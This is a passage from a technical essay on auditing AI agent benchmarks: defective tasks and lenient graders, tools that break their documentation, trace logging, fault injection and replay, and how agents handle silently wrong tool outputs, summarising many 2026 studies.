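An auditor's false alarms are easier to count than the defects it misses, because nobody has a complete list of real defects. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 provided a partial list when they proposed fixes to 22 of its 89 tasks without having seen Wang and colleagues' findings. Four of these changes raised resource limits or repaired the reference solution. Wang and colleagues broke the other 18 down into 21 issues, with 10 in the instructions, 7 in the graders and 4 in the environment.

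In `install-windows-3.11`, the test looked for a connection to the virtual machine at a fixed location that the prompt never gave. In `train-fasttext`, the grader's software could not load models made by the library it was testing. `extract-moves-from-video` depended on a live YouTube link, so the maintainers put the video into the task's own files. In `protein-assembly`, an online database changed its entries after the task was created, and the reference solution stopped working. The last two tasks worked at first and became defective later, so a single audit before release would not have been enough.

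With access to recorded runs, the auditor found 14 of the 21 issues, or 17 with a looser standard for a match. One of the 14 is that some tests download data from the internet. According to Wang and colleagues' own list, the maintainers' fix left this unchanged, so 14 may be slightly too high. The auditor missed the unstated requirement in `query-optimize` that the database file stay unchanged. It also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. Reviewers checked 11 findings on seven of these tasks and found eight correct, one partly correct and two wrong.

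### Cross-checking the parts of a task

BenchGuard, a simpler method from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), puts a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings into a single prompt and has a model look for inconsistencies among them. Many defects show up only when these parts are compared. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instruction named the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution read `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. In another, the instruction asked for chemical structures in SMILES, a text notation, but the grading script searched for drug names.

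Tu and colleagues reported 12 defects that BenchGuard's audits found in the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's makers confirmed all of them. Their confirmation is good evidence that the defects are real, but it doesn't show how many others the audits missed.

In a better test, models audited 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Domain experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, and Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues. The best single model found 13 of them, and five models together found 20. The audit with five models cost less than $15.

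Using five models gives reviewers a longer list to read. Together the models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including repeats. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that did not match an expert revision and considered 24 strong candidates for real inconsistencies, which formed five groups after duplicates were merged. The other findings were mostly warnings about scoring, scientific judgement calls, data conventions and minor clarifications. Sorting them took less than an hour.

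Some of the unmatched findings are real problems. In one task, the reference solution silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not marked it. Tu and colleagues therefore report how often findings agree with the human revisions and do not call this figure precision.

### Tools that break their own documentation

Audits of instructions and tests usually assume that the tools work. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, tested this for tools that change something, such as a booking or a patient record. For most of the tools, they turned the documentation into a contract, a file of checkable conditions that each cite the lines of documentation they come from. A program builds a fresh environment, saves its state, calls the tool, saves the state again and checks the difference against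 the contract. A price lookup like the one in the filter example changes nothing, so this audit would not cover it.

tau2-bench, the successor to TAU-bench, has a faulty tool that adds mobile data to a customer's phone line. The tool's documentation requires the line to be active. When the program called it on a suspended line, the tool still added 40 GB and drafted a bill for $80, because someone had disabled the code that checks the line's status.

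MedAgentBench, which simulates hospital records, has a fault that affects its grading. When an agent sends a change to a patient's record, the reply says the request executed successfully, but the record stays the same. This is a deliberate simplification described in the benchmark's paper, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader takes the success message as evidence that the record changed, so the score shows whether the agent sent the right request. An agent that reread the record would find the old version and could reasonably conclude that its request had failed.

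Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless only if the agent can read about it. By the same rule, WorkBench's limit of five search results stopped being a tool fault once the tool's description mentioned it.

Researchers confirmed seven tool defects and one grader defect across 34 tools in four benchmarks. These counts can't give a general defect rate, because the researchers chose some of the tools for defects they already knew about. They checked a complete set only for AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool use under security threats, where at least 5 of the 25 state-changing tools did not match their documentation. For example, a car rental tool repeats the requested end time in its success message but does not store it.

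In a test with planted defects, all 25 of the program's flags were right. In five harmless cases built to look like defects, it raised two false alarms. One came when a call set a reservation's baggage to the number it already had. The state didn't change, so the program reported that the tool had ignored the argument. The program missed most of the planted defects in the real tools, catching only 11 of 51, so a tool that passes this check may still be broken.

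Finding a broken tool doesn't show that it caused a particular failure. None of the benchmark's reference solutions uses the phone tool on an inactive line, so Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution calls this tool and added steps that suspend the line before the call and reactivate it afterwards. The grader gave full marks to all 1,120 runs with the broken tool and failed all of them once the tool worked as documented. But nobody knows how often an agent would call the tool on an inactive line without the added steps. To blame the tool for a failed run, one has to check that the run called it under the conditions that trigger the fault.

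### Running graders on answers of known quality

The most direct check on a grader is to give it work whose quality is already known. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Veritas* because they were building a system that writes graders automatically and needed official verdicts they could trust for comparison. For each task, they assembled test submissions. The reference solution should pass, as should an equivalent, such as the same solution with an extra harmless lookup. An empty submission should fail, as should a near-miss, such as the reference solution with one step left out.

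They ran up to five checks with these submissions, depending on the benchmark:

- The grader must accept the reference solution.
- It must accept some submissions and reject others.
- If someone deletes one of its checks, at least one submission must reveal the deletion.
- A person must settle every unexpected verdict.
- Three repeated runs must give the same verdicts.

Of the graders for 146 airline and banking tasks from tau2-bench, 89 handled all the submissions correctly. Another 33 accepted at least one incorrect near-miss, and on average these 33 caught only 53% of the near-misses. In the other 24 tasks, the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. None of the graders rejected an equivalent solution, so every grading error on this set was a wrong submission that passed.

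MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tasks, uses a language model as its grader, which failed some correct answers and passed some wrong ones. In 72 tasks, it gave different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature 0. In 47 tasks, it rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by 5%, but it failed answers that were off by 4% in 100 tasks and passed answers that were off by 6% in 40.

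Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark with a separate grading program for each task. A language model read the programs for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected defects, eight of which cited code that did not exist. A second model, told to reject a report if there was any doubt, tried to refute the others, and 158 survived. Most of the rejected reports described real code, but the second model considered its behaviour intended or less serious than claimed.

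The researchers turned 70 of the surviving reports into submissions and ran them, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Another 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in the researchers' own environment, and one failed to run. The surviving reports were therefore reliable where a test was possible, but a person working from the original list of 723 would have to read about 20 reports for each confirmed defect. The confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks.

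On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution also failed the official tests on 22 of 66 tasks when Zhang and colleagues ran it, and 10 more tasks gave no verdict. They attributed this to their own set-up and excluded the tasks without counting them as defects, which is fair to the benchmark's makers. The source of the problem matters less when deciding whether to blame a model, because a model's failure is not evidence about the model if the reference solution fails in the same environment.

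### What happens if only failures get an audit

Developers tend to investigate failures, since a pass rarely prompts questions. If they audit only the failed runs, every result they correct changes from a fail to a pass, so the score can only go up.

Let *s* be the true share of runs with correct work, α the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, and β the share of incorrect runs that it accepts. The measured score is:

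*m* = *s*(1 − α) + (1 − *s*)β

Suppose the true success rate *s* is 60%, and the grader fails 10% of correct runs (α) and passes 15% of incorrect ones (β). It then wrongly fails 6% of all runs and wrongly passes another 6%, so the errors cancel and the measured score is also 60%. A perfect audit of only the failures corrects the wrongly failed runs but misses the wrongly passed ones, which raises the score to 66% and makes it less accurate. After such an audit, the score is always *s* + (1 − *s*)β, which is never below the true value.

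Evidence on graders suggests that β is not small. Of the 158 defects that survived refutation in Agents' Last Exam, 91 make the grader too lenient and 29 make it too strict. One grader compares five totals and gives full marks even if every transaction goes to an "unknown customer". For DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the reference patch, and in 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete patch got full marks. They also cite a 2025 audit by Yu and colleagues, which found that tests accepted wrong patches in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's February audit chose its tasks by how often models failed them, so it could not have found such defects among the 362 tasks it left out.

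Removing suspect tasks can produce a similar effect. Wang and colleagues recomputed public scores without the flagged tasks, and the average rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. They take this as a sign that defective tasks distort the scores, but a score rises whenever the removed tasks were harder than average. For example, if a model passes 70 of 100 tasks and an auditor removes 20, of which the model had passed 8, its score rises from 70% to 77.5% (62 of 80), even if all 20 tasks were sound.

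Wang and colleagues tested whether their auditor, which can see the test results in the recorded runs, was simply flagging failed runs. On most of the benchmarks, it also flagged a sizeable share of the tasks that the agent had passed, sometimes more than the auditor without access to runs flagged. The flags therefore probably don't just repeat the scores, but this doesn't show that the higher scores are more accurate.

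The remedy is to audit passes as well as failures. If reviewers check a random sample of each, and overturn a share *p* of the passes and a share *f* of the failures, the corrected score is:

corrected score = *m*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*f*

In the example above, they would overturn 10% of the passes and 15% of the failures, which gives 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 60%, the true value. The artifact audit of SWE-Bench Pro could find lenient tests because it did not depend on failures. The engineers discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with this defect instead of writing new tests, which removed the false passes on those tasks but also made the benchmark smaller.

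### An order for the checks

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. A failed run is good evidence of a model error only if the task has passed the first six.

1. **Run the reference solution three times in the agent's environment.** If it ever fails, repair the set-up or set the task aside.
2. **Submit an empty solution.** If it passes, a pass on this task means little.
3. **Read the grader's log for the failed run.** Check that the tests ran, that the grader could apply them to the agent's files, and that it did not count a skipped test as a failure.
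4. **List everything the tests require.** Find each item in the instruction, the supplied files or the standard knowledge of the field. A language model can make a first list, but expect a substantial share of false alarms.
5. **Compare the tools that the run used with their descriptions.** Look at the state of the environment before and after a call, not only at the success message.
6. **Compare the agent's solution with the instruction before looking at the reference solution.** If it fits a reasonable reading, the task is at fault, as with "Sample.app". Leave the final decision to a person who knows the field.
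7. **Submit a near-miss and an equivalent solution, and review a sample of passed runs.** This is the only step that finds most lenient graders.
8. **Repair the instruction if the tests are sound, and have someone who has not seen the solution work from the new text.** If the tests are wrong, discard the task or write new tests and validate them in the same way.
9. **Run every system again on the repaired version.** A score on the old tasks and a score on the new ones are not comparable, and the number of discarded tasks belongs next to the result.

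## Reading the run's record for tool and infrastructure faults

An agent can still fail a sound task because a server went down for a minute or a tool returned one wrong value. An engineer can find evidence of such a fault in the run's record only if the software logged the right fields.

### What to log

Monitoring software stores a run as a tree of spans. A span is one timed operation, such as a model call, a tool call or a request from one agent to another. An agent's span contains the spans for its calls. Each span has an identifier, a kind, a name, a status, a start time, a duration, an input and an output.

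In the no-invoice version of the filter order, the price lookup might leave a span with status "ok", a duration of 0.3 seconds, the filter's name as input and $41.00 as output. Only the output is wrong, so a log without outputs would contain no sign of the fault.

Logging software may omit outputs by default. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for such logs, and its conventions for AI applications are still in development. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span (record) for a document search must include an error type only if the search ended in an error. The search text and the returned documents are recorded only if someone opts in, and the conventions include a warning that the search text may contain sensitive information. With the default fields, a search that returns the wrong documents without an error looks the same as one that returns the right ones.

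In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) measured how much missing fields impair diagnosis. They generated 216 faulty and 96 clean runs of a task that updates one record in a system. In each faulty run, one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Some steps later, a tool follows that reference and successfully updates the wrong record, and a final check finds the mismatch. Five language models had to decide whether each run had failed and, if so, at which step the trouble began.

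With the full log, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 identified the right step in 97.2% of the faulty runs, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.7 Max, did so in 33.8%. Zhu and Pu then cut the log down to statuses, tool names, arguments and the links between steps. All five models still detected nearly every failure, but none identified the right step in more than 0.5% of runs. In 97.9% of their answers, they attributed the failure to the update itself, the most visible symptom.

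The models relied most on one field, the component's decision about which reference to use, and every model scored zero without it. The test's design partly guaranteed these low scores, because the faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the wrong choice occurred. Without the decision field, the two logs in a pair are identical and a reader can only guess. The clean design also helps explain the high scores on full logs. On 218 failures that nobody had injected, taken from the dataset in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the same models found the labelled step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of runs with full logs, and in none with the contents redacted.

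A log that looks complete can lead a model to a confident diagnosis that the evidence doesn't support. The identical pairs showed this, since the only supportable answer to them is that the evidence is insufficient. When the logs were sparse, no model claimed to know the step. When the logs were rich but still lacked the deciding field, Claude Opus 5 named a single step in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Telling the models to rule out the alternatives first reduced the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but had no effect on the other two. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to name a step more often when the log did contain the answer (34.0% of cases, up from 24.3%).

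The log should also contain the model's input at each step. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a judge given only the agents' outputs identified the right agent in 51% of runs and the right step in 16%. When it was also given their inputs, it identified the right agent in 62% and the right step in 28%. Some harness faults, such as Claude Code's repeated clearing of earlier reasoning, are visible only in the inputs.

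*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that developers should log both the sampling settings they requested and the ones the software actually sent to the model provider. Recording the container's memory use and exit status also helps identify infrastructure faults, because a process that the system kills may not have time to write an error.

### Ten injected faults

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested how well language models can read such records. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, consists of runs from five applications, which between them write database queries, books, social media posts and landing pages, and assess job candidates. Each application has three to five agents that call tools and pass tasks to one another. Every agent used Qwen3.5-9B, run on a local server at temperature 0.

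The researchers placed interceptors between the agents and whatever they called, including tools, the model, other agents and guardrails (checks that block requests that violate a policy). An interceptor could delay a response, replace it, raise an error or send a call to the wrong place. Each application ran on five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types. This gave 25 clean runs and 250 faulty ones, with each faulty run matched to a clean run on the same input.

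Zhang and colleagues kept the model, the input and the state of the tools fixed, so they attribute any difference between paired runs to the injected fault. Temperature 0 makes that attribution plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Shah observed exact repetition from a local model that used a fixed seed and handled one request at a time, whereas the book-writing application drafts several chapters at once. Timing did vary. A 15-second delay in a request between agents changed the measured duration by −3 to +26 seconds, because the span also covers the second agent's work.

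The table below lists the faults and where each one appears. The last two columns are for a 14-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested. They show in how many runs, out of 25, each model named the correct fault in its first three guesses.

| Fault | Sign | Where it shows | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | Error status | One record | 25 | 24 |
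| Request to another agent times out | Timeout error | One record | 20 | 23 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | Long duration | One record | 9 | 11 |
| Another agent responds 15 seconds late | Long duration, often masked | One record | 13 | 7 |
| Tool call repeats | Three or more identical calls | One record | 6 | 2 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | Output over 1.3 times the clean size | Beside a clean run | 1 | 0 |
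| Tool output altered | Different output | Beside a clean run | 5 | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Different tool | Beside a clean run | 5 | 3 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Different recipient | Beside a clean run | 3 | 10 |
| Guardrail passes a forbidden request | "Pass" where the policy requires a block | Only beside the policy | 1 | 1 |

Before the test, an automated audit compared each faulty run with its clean partner to check for the expected sign of the fault. When the sign was missing, the researchers repaired the injector instead of dropping the run, which avoids a bias towards easy cases. They also removed every marker that would reveal the injection.

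### What the models found

The median full record in AgentChaosBench is about 108,000 tokens long, and the longest is about 638,000. Zhang and colleagues therefore also wrote a summary of each record, with one line per span. Each line gives the span's status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and the first few words of its output. In one example, this reduced a span from 13,802 characters to 245. The summary does not mark anything as unusual. DeepSeek-v4-pro did about equally well with the summaries and the full records, but the full records cost 8.6 times as much to process.

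The models had to choose among the ten faults and "no fault", so random guessing would be right 9% of the time. On the summaries, four models with up to 14 billion parameters put the correct fault first in 13.6% to 19.2% of the faulty runs, and DeepSeek-v4-pro did so in 24.8%. The models named the affected component correctly in 20% to 31% of the runs where one applied. They got both the fault and the component right in 8% to 22%.

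Most of the successes came from the two faults that leave an explicit error. For the other eight faults, the correct answer was among DeepSeek-v4-pro's first three guesses in 38 of 200 runs, or 19%. Three random picks from the eleven options would include the correct answer 27% of the time.

The results for slow tools and repeated calls are especially poor given that every summary line shows the duration and the number of identical calls. A short script can count identical calls without a model, but Zhang and colleagues left such a rule-based detector for later work. Durations need a separate threshold for each tool or agent, because a 15-second delay stands out in a quick lookup but not in an agent's work on a book chapter, which took over two minutes in one run.

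On the 25 clean runs, the 14-billion-parameter model reported no fault in 24 and DeepSeek-v4-pro in 22, while the smallest model reported a fault in all but one. Where faults are rare, even DeepSeek-v4-pro's false-alarm rate of 12% would make most of its flags wrong. If 2 runs in 100 contained a fault and the model caught both, it would also flag about 12 of the other 98, so only about one flag in seven would be right.

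DeepSeek-v4-pro's first guess also changed in 48% of cases when the researchers reran it at temperature 0, although its overall accuracy stayed within a point. An engineer using it to diagnose a single failed run could therefore get a different first guess by asking again.

### What a clean run adds

Zhang and colleagues then gave three of the smaller models the matching clean run along with the faulty one. The share of runs with the correct fault among the first three guesses rose by 3.9, 4.9 and 10.7 percentage points, and the largest of the three models gained the most. That model improved by 55 points on oversized responses and 35 on slow tools, where the clean run shows a normal size or duration for comparison.

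Recognition of altered tool outputs, the fault closest to the $41.00 price, fell by 5 to 15 points when the model was also given the clean run, even though that run contained the correct output. Recognition of bypassed guardrails did not improve either, because the guardrail had also returned "pass" in the clean run, and deciding that a pass was wrong requires the policy.

A program can list every output that differs between two runs, but it can't identify which differences matter. *DuoTrace*, a filter from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), learns what successful runs look like and scores each step of a failed run by how far it departs from that pattern. It improved the accuracy of all six diagnosis methods tested in the paper. The paper acknowledges that a harmless deviation can still score high, and that the filter may drop a fault that looks normal before the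 judge reads it.

A clean run is also harder to get outside an experiment. In AgentChaosBench, the researchers could switch the fault off. But if a company's price tool has wrongly returned $41.00 all week, yesterday's run contains the same error, and comparing the two runs won't reveal it. The clean run has to come from a time when the tool worked, or from a copy of the tool known to be sound. If the run's record contradicts itself, as in the invoice version of the filter order, the engineer can find the problem without a second run.

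AgentChaosBench tests whether a detector can find environment faults, but not whether it can tell them apart from the model's bad decisions, which is the central question in failure attribution. Every faulty run contains an injected environment fault, and "model error" is not among the eleven possible answers. If Qwen3.5-9B misread a correct tool result in a run with no injected fault, the right label would still be "no fault". The labels also record which fault the researchers injected, not whether it made the task fail. For example, an agent could wait out a 15-second delay and finish normally.

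### Recording and replaying the environment

Comparing a run with a clean one is easier when only one thing differs between them. *Replayable Financial Agents* describes two ways to repeat a run. In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again, so a different result can come from the agent or from the tools. In a controlled replay, the agent receives fixed tool responses, so the tools can't cause a different result.

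AgentCheck, a program by Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, uses controlled replay to test how one tool fault affects an agent. It works in up to three runs:

1. In the clean run, the agent uses its real tools. AgentCheck stores each response under the tool's name, the arguments and the number of the call.
2. In the faulted run, the agent starts the same task again. Matching calls get the stored responses, except for one chosen call, where AgentCheck returns a faulty response. If the agent then makes a call with no stored match, that call goes to the live tool.
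3. In the mitigated run, the developer adds a possible fix, such as an automatic retry, and AgentCheck injects the same fault at the same call.

Ordinary tool faults, such as timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and renamed fields, usually show in the tool's response. A tool can also return outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data without an error.

One test used a tool that checks whether a schedule is valid. In the clean run, the tool returned a verdict and the agent reported it. When AgentCheck made the same call time out, the agent still claimed the schedule was valid. With an automatic retry, the second call returned the verdict and the agent reported it correctly. The first two runs show that the timeout triggered the false report. The agent could have said that it had received no verdict, so under the two-sided test this is a tool fault that the agent could have caught.

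The retry raised the weakest agent's success rate on timeouts and similar errors from as low as 30% to 100%. This result applies to faults that affect a single call. If the service stayed down, the retry would fail too. On outdated data, the same agent passed only three or four of ten scenarios whichever fix was used, probably because an outdated response contains no error to trigger a retry. The next section covers how agents behave when a tool returns a wrong answer without reporting an error.

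Mazumder and Lia repeated 36 of their 120 scenarios with the same stored responses and got the same pass or fail each time. They conclude that a difference between two runs comes from the injected fault, not noise. This conclusion is reasonable for their built-in scenarios, where every response is fixed, but less certain with live tools. Once the agent takes a new path, it may reach a tool whose data has changed since the clean run. AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, so it can't reproduce a failure that requires two faults together.

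Chronicle (Chawla and Koul, 2026) does the reverse, keeping the model's responses fixed while new tool code runs. It records each model call, tool call and routing decision, and a developer chooses which of these to run live. In one case, an order worth about $1,000 led to a sale of 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. Chronicle replayed the model's recorded request and ran the order tool live, first unchanged and then with a limit on the order's value. The old tool made the sale again, and the new one blocked it.

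This gave the expected result in all six of Chawla and Koul's cases, but each had only three steps and a simulated model. The tests cover little beyond the recorded failure. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and 110 of these could not alter the outcome on the recorded input, so no test built from that recording could detect them. Chronicle also can't yet reproduce an error that a replayed call originally raised, which limits its use for loud tool faults.

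Replay is faithful only if the record includes everything that affected the run. Luan and colleagues require the replay to use the same task, starting state, code and settings, and the log to include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that changed the state. Before returning a stored response, their program checks that the request and its position in the run match the record. Chronicle only counts the calls of each kind, so it detects an extra call but not a change in the order of calls.

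*Replayable Financial Agents* points out that when a tool changes the state of a system, that state also needs to be reset between attempts. Tools that send payments or delete files should run in an isolated copy of the system during any of these tests.

### One failed run

An engineer with one failed run can work through the record in this order, starting with the checks that need neither a model nor a second run.

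1. Check that the record is complete. If it stops in the middle of a call, look in the server's log for a restart, a lost connection or a memory kill. Until that has an explanation, the run is not evidence about the model.
2. Find the first error status and compare the call with the tool's description. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, separate an incorrect call from a runtime error while a tool carries out a call. If the arguments break the tool's stated rules, the error points to the model. If they follow the rules, it points to the tool or the infrastructure.
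3. Read what the agent did after the error. If it retried successfully, the cause of the failure is probably elsewhere.
4. Use a script to list calls that took far longer than usual for that tool and calls that repeat with identical input. For each repeat, check whether the harness retried automatically or the model asked again.
5. Trace the final answer back to the tool outputs it relied on, including those with the status "ok". Compare each one with the tool's description and with everything else the agent had seen. If another result contradicts it, the agent had a chance to notice.
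6. If the tool only reads data, send it the same call again and check the response against an independent source. A correct response now does not prove that the earlier one was correct, so keep the original from the log.
7. Find a successful run with the same input from a time when the tools worked, and compare the two up to the first difference. Use several successful runs if possible, because harmless differences are common.
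8. If one response looks wrong, replay the run with a sound response in its place. Do this several times, and run the same number of replays with the original response.
9. If the log lacks the field that would decide between two causes, record the cause as unknown.

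## When a tool returns a wrong answer and the agent believes it

In the invoice version of the filter order, the tool returns a wrong price of $41.00, and the agent declines the order even though it has already read the right price on an invoice. The tool started the failure, but the agent had the information to prevent it. In an early study of such cases, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models a broken calculator and found that the models tended to copy its wrong answers. Researchers still label such failures in different ways.

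### The tool, the agent or both

The argument for blaming the tool is that the agent would not have failed this way if the tool had returned the right answer. Developers give an agent a price tool because the model doesn't know the price, and an agent that had to verify every result would gain little from tools. The tool is also the right place for the fix, because every agent that calls it benefits.

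*VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for finding which agents in a team caused a failure, has a similar rule for agents. A judge must not blame an agent that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless its own action contributed to the failure. If we treat the price tool as the faulty agent, this rule correctly clears the filter agent in the no-invoice version. In the invoice version, the verdict depends on whether ignoring the invoice counts as contributing, which the rule doesn't specify.

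The argument for blaming the agent is that all tools sometimes fail, the developer may not control the tools, and the user sees only the agent's answer. A human buyer who had the invoice on the desk and still turned down the order would get some of the blame. Kraishan (2026) adds in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that ordinary monitoring catches tools that return errors, so the user most needs the agent's judgement when a tool is wrong and reports no error.

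Some benchmarks score agents this way. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) splits a tool call into stages and treats the handling of the tool's output as one stage where the agent can fail. It tested seven models with altered tool descriptions, user requests, tool outputs and runtime conditions, and the altered outputs were the main bottleneck. This approach counts both versions of the example as agent failures, which is fair for the invoice version but not for the no-invoice version, where the agent had no reason to doubt the price.

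A split verdict records the origin of the failure and any missed detection separately. The tool is the origin in both versions, but the agent missed something only in the invoice version. A developer can use the origin to decide what to repair, and a trainer can use the missed-detection field to judge the agent's decision.

*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, replays a failed run where feasible, changing the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If that doesn't isolate one cause, it labels the failure with several causes or as "unknown", partly so that the model doesn't learn to work around a broken tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools called ToolUniverse, warns that the tool alone does not always explain a silent failure.

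The main objection to a split verdict is that annotators judge with hindsight. An annotator who knows the true price is $14.00 will find the invoice more striking than the agent had reason to. The annotator therefore needs a rule based on what the agent had seen, and the rule should take into account how well agents actually notice wrong results.

### How often agents notice

Kraishan tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading interface and a travel booking service. The Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families each supplied two models, a reasoning model that deliberates before it answers and an ordinary one. In each faulty trial, a layer around the tools injected one fault, once. The silent fault let the call succeed and changed only the returned value. It changed a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

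A language model then read the call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there was a fault. Its labels matched Kraishan's on 85.9% of the 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand.

Of the 1,920 trials, 1,694 were usable. The other 226 were unusable mainly because some faults fired only if the agent called a particular tool. The last column of the table shows how often the environment ended in the same state as in a separate fault-free run of the same model and task.

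| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool missing | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed all three loud faults at nearly the same rate, 91.3% overall, although the faults call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result.

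Agents didn't notice 41% of the wrong values, but we can't count all of these misses as model errors. Some values were easy to catch, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that was shorter than it had been a moment earlier. In some trials the agent even reconciled the wrong value with what the conversation had already established. But a price that is 20% too high may contradict nothing in the run, and the published rates don't separate these errors from the obvious ones.

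A wrong value barely changed the final database state, because the agent often only read the value and repeated it to the user. A grader that checks only that state would pass many of these runs even though the user got a wrong answer.

Across 450 matched pairs of faulty trials, the reasoning models treated the result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered at about the same rate. The gap in noticing the problem was largest for Qwen (67.5% with reasoning against 84.0% without), smaller for Claude (82.0% against 88.2%), and too small to distinguish from chance for DeepSeek. Claude's gap disappeared in a broader analysis of all its faulty trials.

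Three pairs are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning models in general. Kraishan also judged whether an agent noticed a problem by what it wrote, so an agent that spotted a problem and didn't mention it counts as having missed it. That could affect reasoning models more if they worked through the problem before writing their reply.

Kraishan also added a line to the prompt of the two Claude models, asking the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Their combined detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%, which is no measurable difference.

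A more detailed warning helped somewhat in ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The prompt told agents that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover, which raised the models' scores by 1.5 to 20.8 points. If a few lines in the prompt would have kept an agent from missing a tool's error, the developer has an easy fix, whichever component is blamed.

### What agents do with the wrong value

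ToolMaze covers nine models and 2,000 task instances with simulated tools. Each fault is explicit or silent and affects either one call or every call to the tool. To recover, an agent has to retry, switch to an equivalent tool or, if neither can work, stop. Even with the warning in the prompt, agents recovered from only about 28% of silent faults that affected one call, compared with 81% of explicit ones. When the fault affected every call, they recovered from about 18% of silent faults and 38% of explicit ones.

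Agents could have recovered from one-off silent faults by calling the same tool again, but they rarely did. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on fault-free tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. These figures come from a line fitted to six models, so the exact ratio matters less than the finding that recovery improved more slowly.

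Once an agent has accepted a wrong value, it often builds on it. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 327 retail tasks in which agents have to search for the right tools among 1,665. In one setting, it replaces tools the agent needs with broken or misleading ones, but always leaves at least one working route to the answer. Of the three kinds of replacement, tools that silently returned bad values lowered accuracy the most for all four models compared.

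After a silent failure, agents passed the bad value to a later tool call in 42.2% of cases. The rate was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. After an explicit error, no agent did this. The later calls can look valid, so an engineer has to trace a wrong answer back through outputs marked "ok".

Liu and colleagues describe the silent failures as superficially plausible, but their example is a tool that returns `refund_status=tuna`. An agent that uses "tuna" as a refund status makes a very different mistake from one that accepts $41.00 for a filter. The 42.2% is not broken down by how believable the values were.

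An agent can also notice a fault and still mishandle it. In one ToolMaze case, an agent recognised that the data was corrupt and had no other tool to use, but passed the data to the next tool instead of stopping. In Kraishan's faulty trials, agents reached the fault-free state 55.6% of the time when they noticed the problem and 55.7% when they didn't, though this comparison mixes faults of different difficulty. Within the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when agents noticed it, but the link weakened when Kraishan also held the model fixed. Recording a missed detection therefore doesn't show that it decided the outcome. To show that, an annotator needs to replay the run with a justified action in its place.

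Some agents even repeat a call after an explicit error. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When choosing among four possible calls, the models gave the call that was about to fail a probability of 0.06. After the harness recorded the failed call and its error in the conversation, that probability rose to 0.54. The models' most likely output was an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

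About 83% of the effect came from having the text of the failed call in the conversation, whatever the tool had replied. The harness put that text there, so it is partly responsible for what looks like a plain model error. When the harness recorded a description of the failure instead, 76% of the effect disappeared. The finding may not extend to larger models. In Kraishan's trials, agents made three or more identical calls in a row after only 0.8 to 1.8% of faults.

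### When doubting the tool is the mistake

The first row of Kraishan's table matters as much as the last. Agents treated 26.8% of sound results as problems, so some of the reactions to wrong values would have happened anyway. If unrelated reactions are equally common in both cases, the share *d* of wrong values that the agents noticed because they were wrong follows from:

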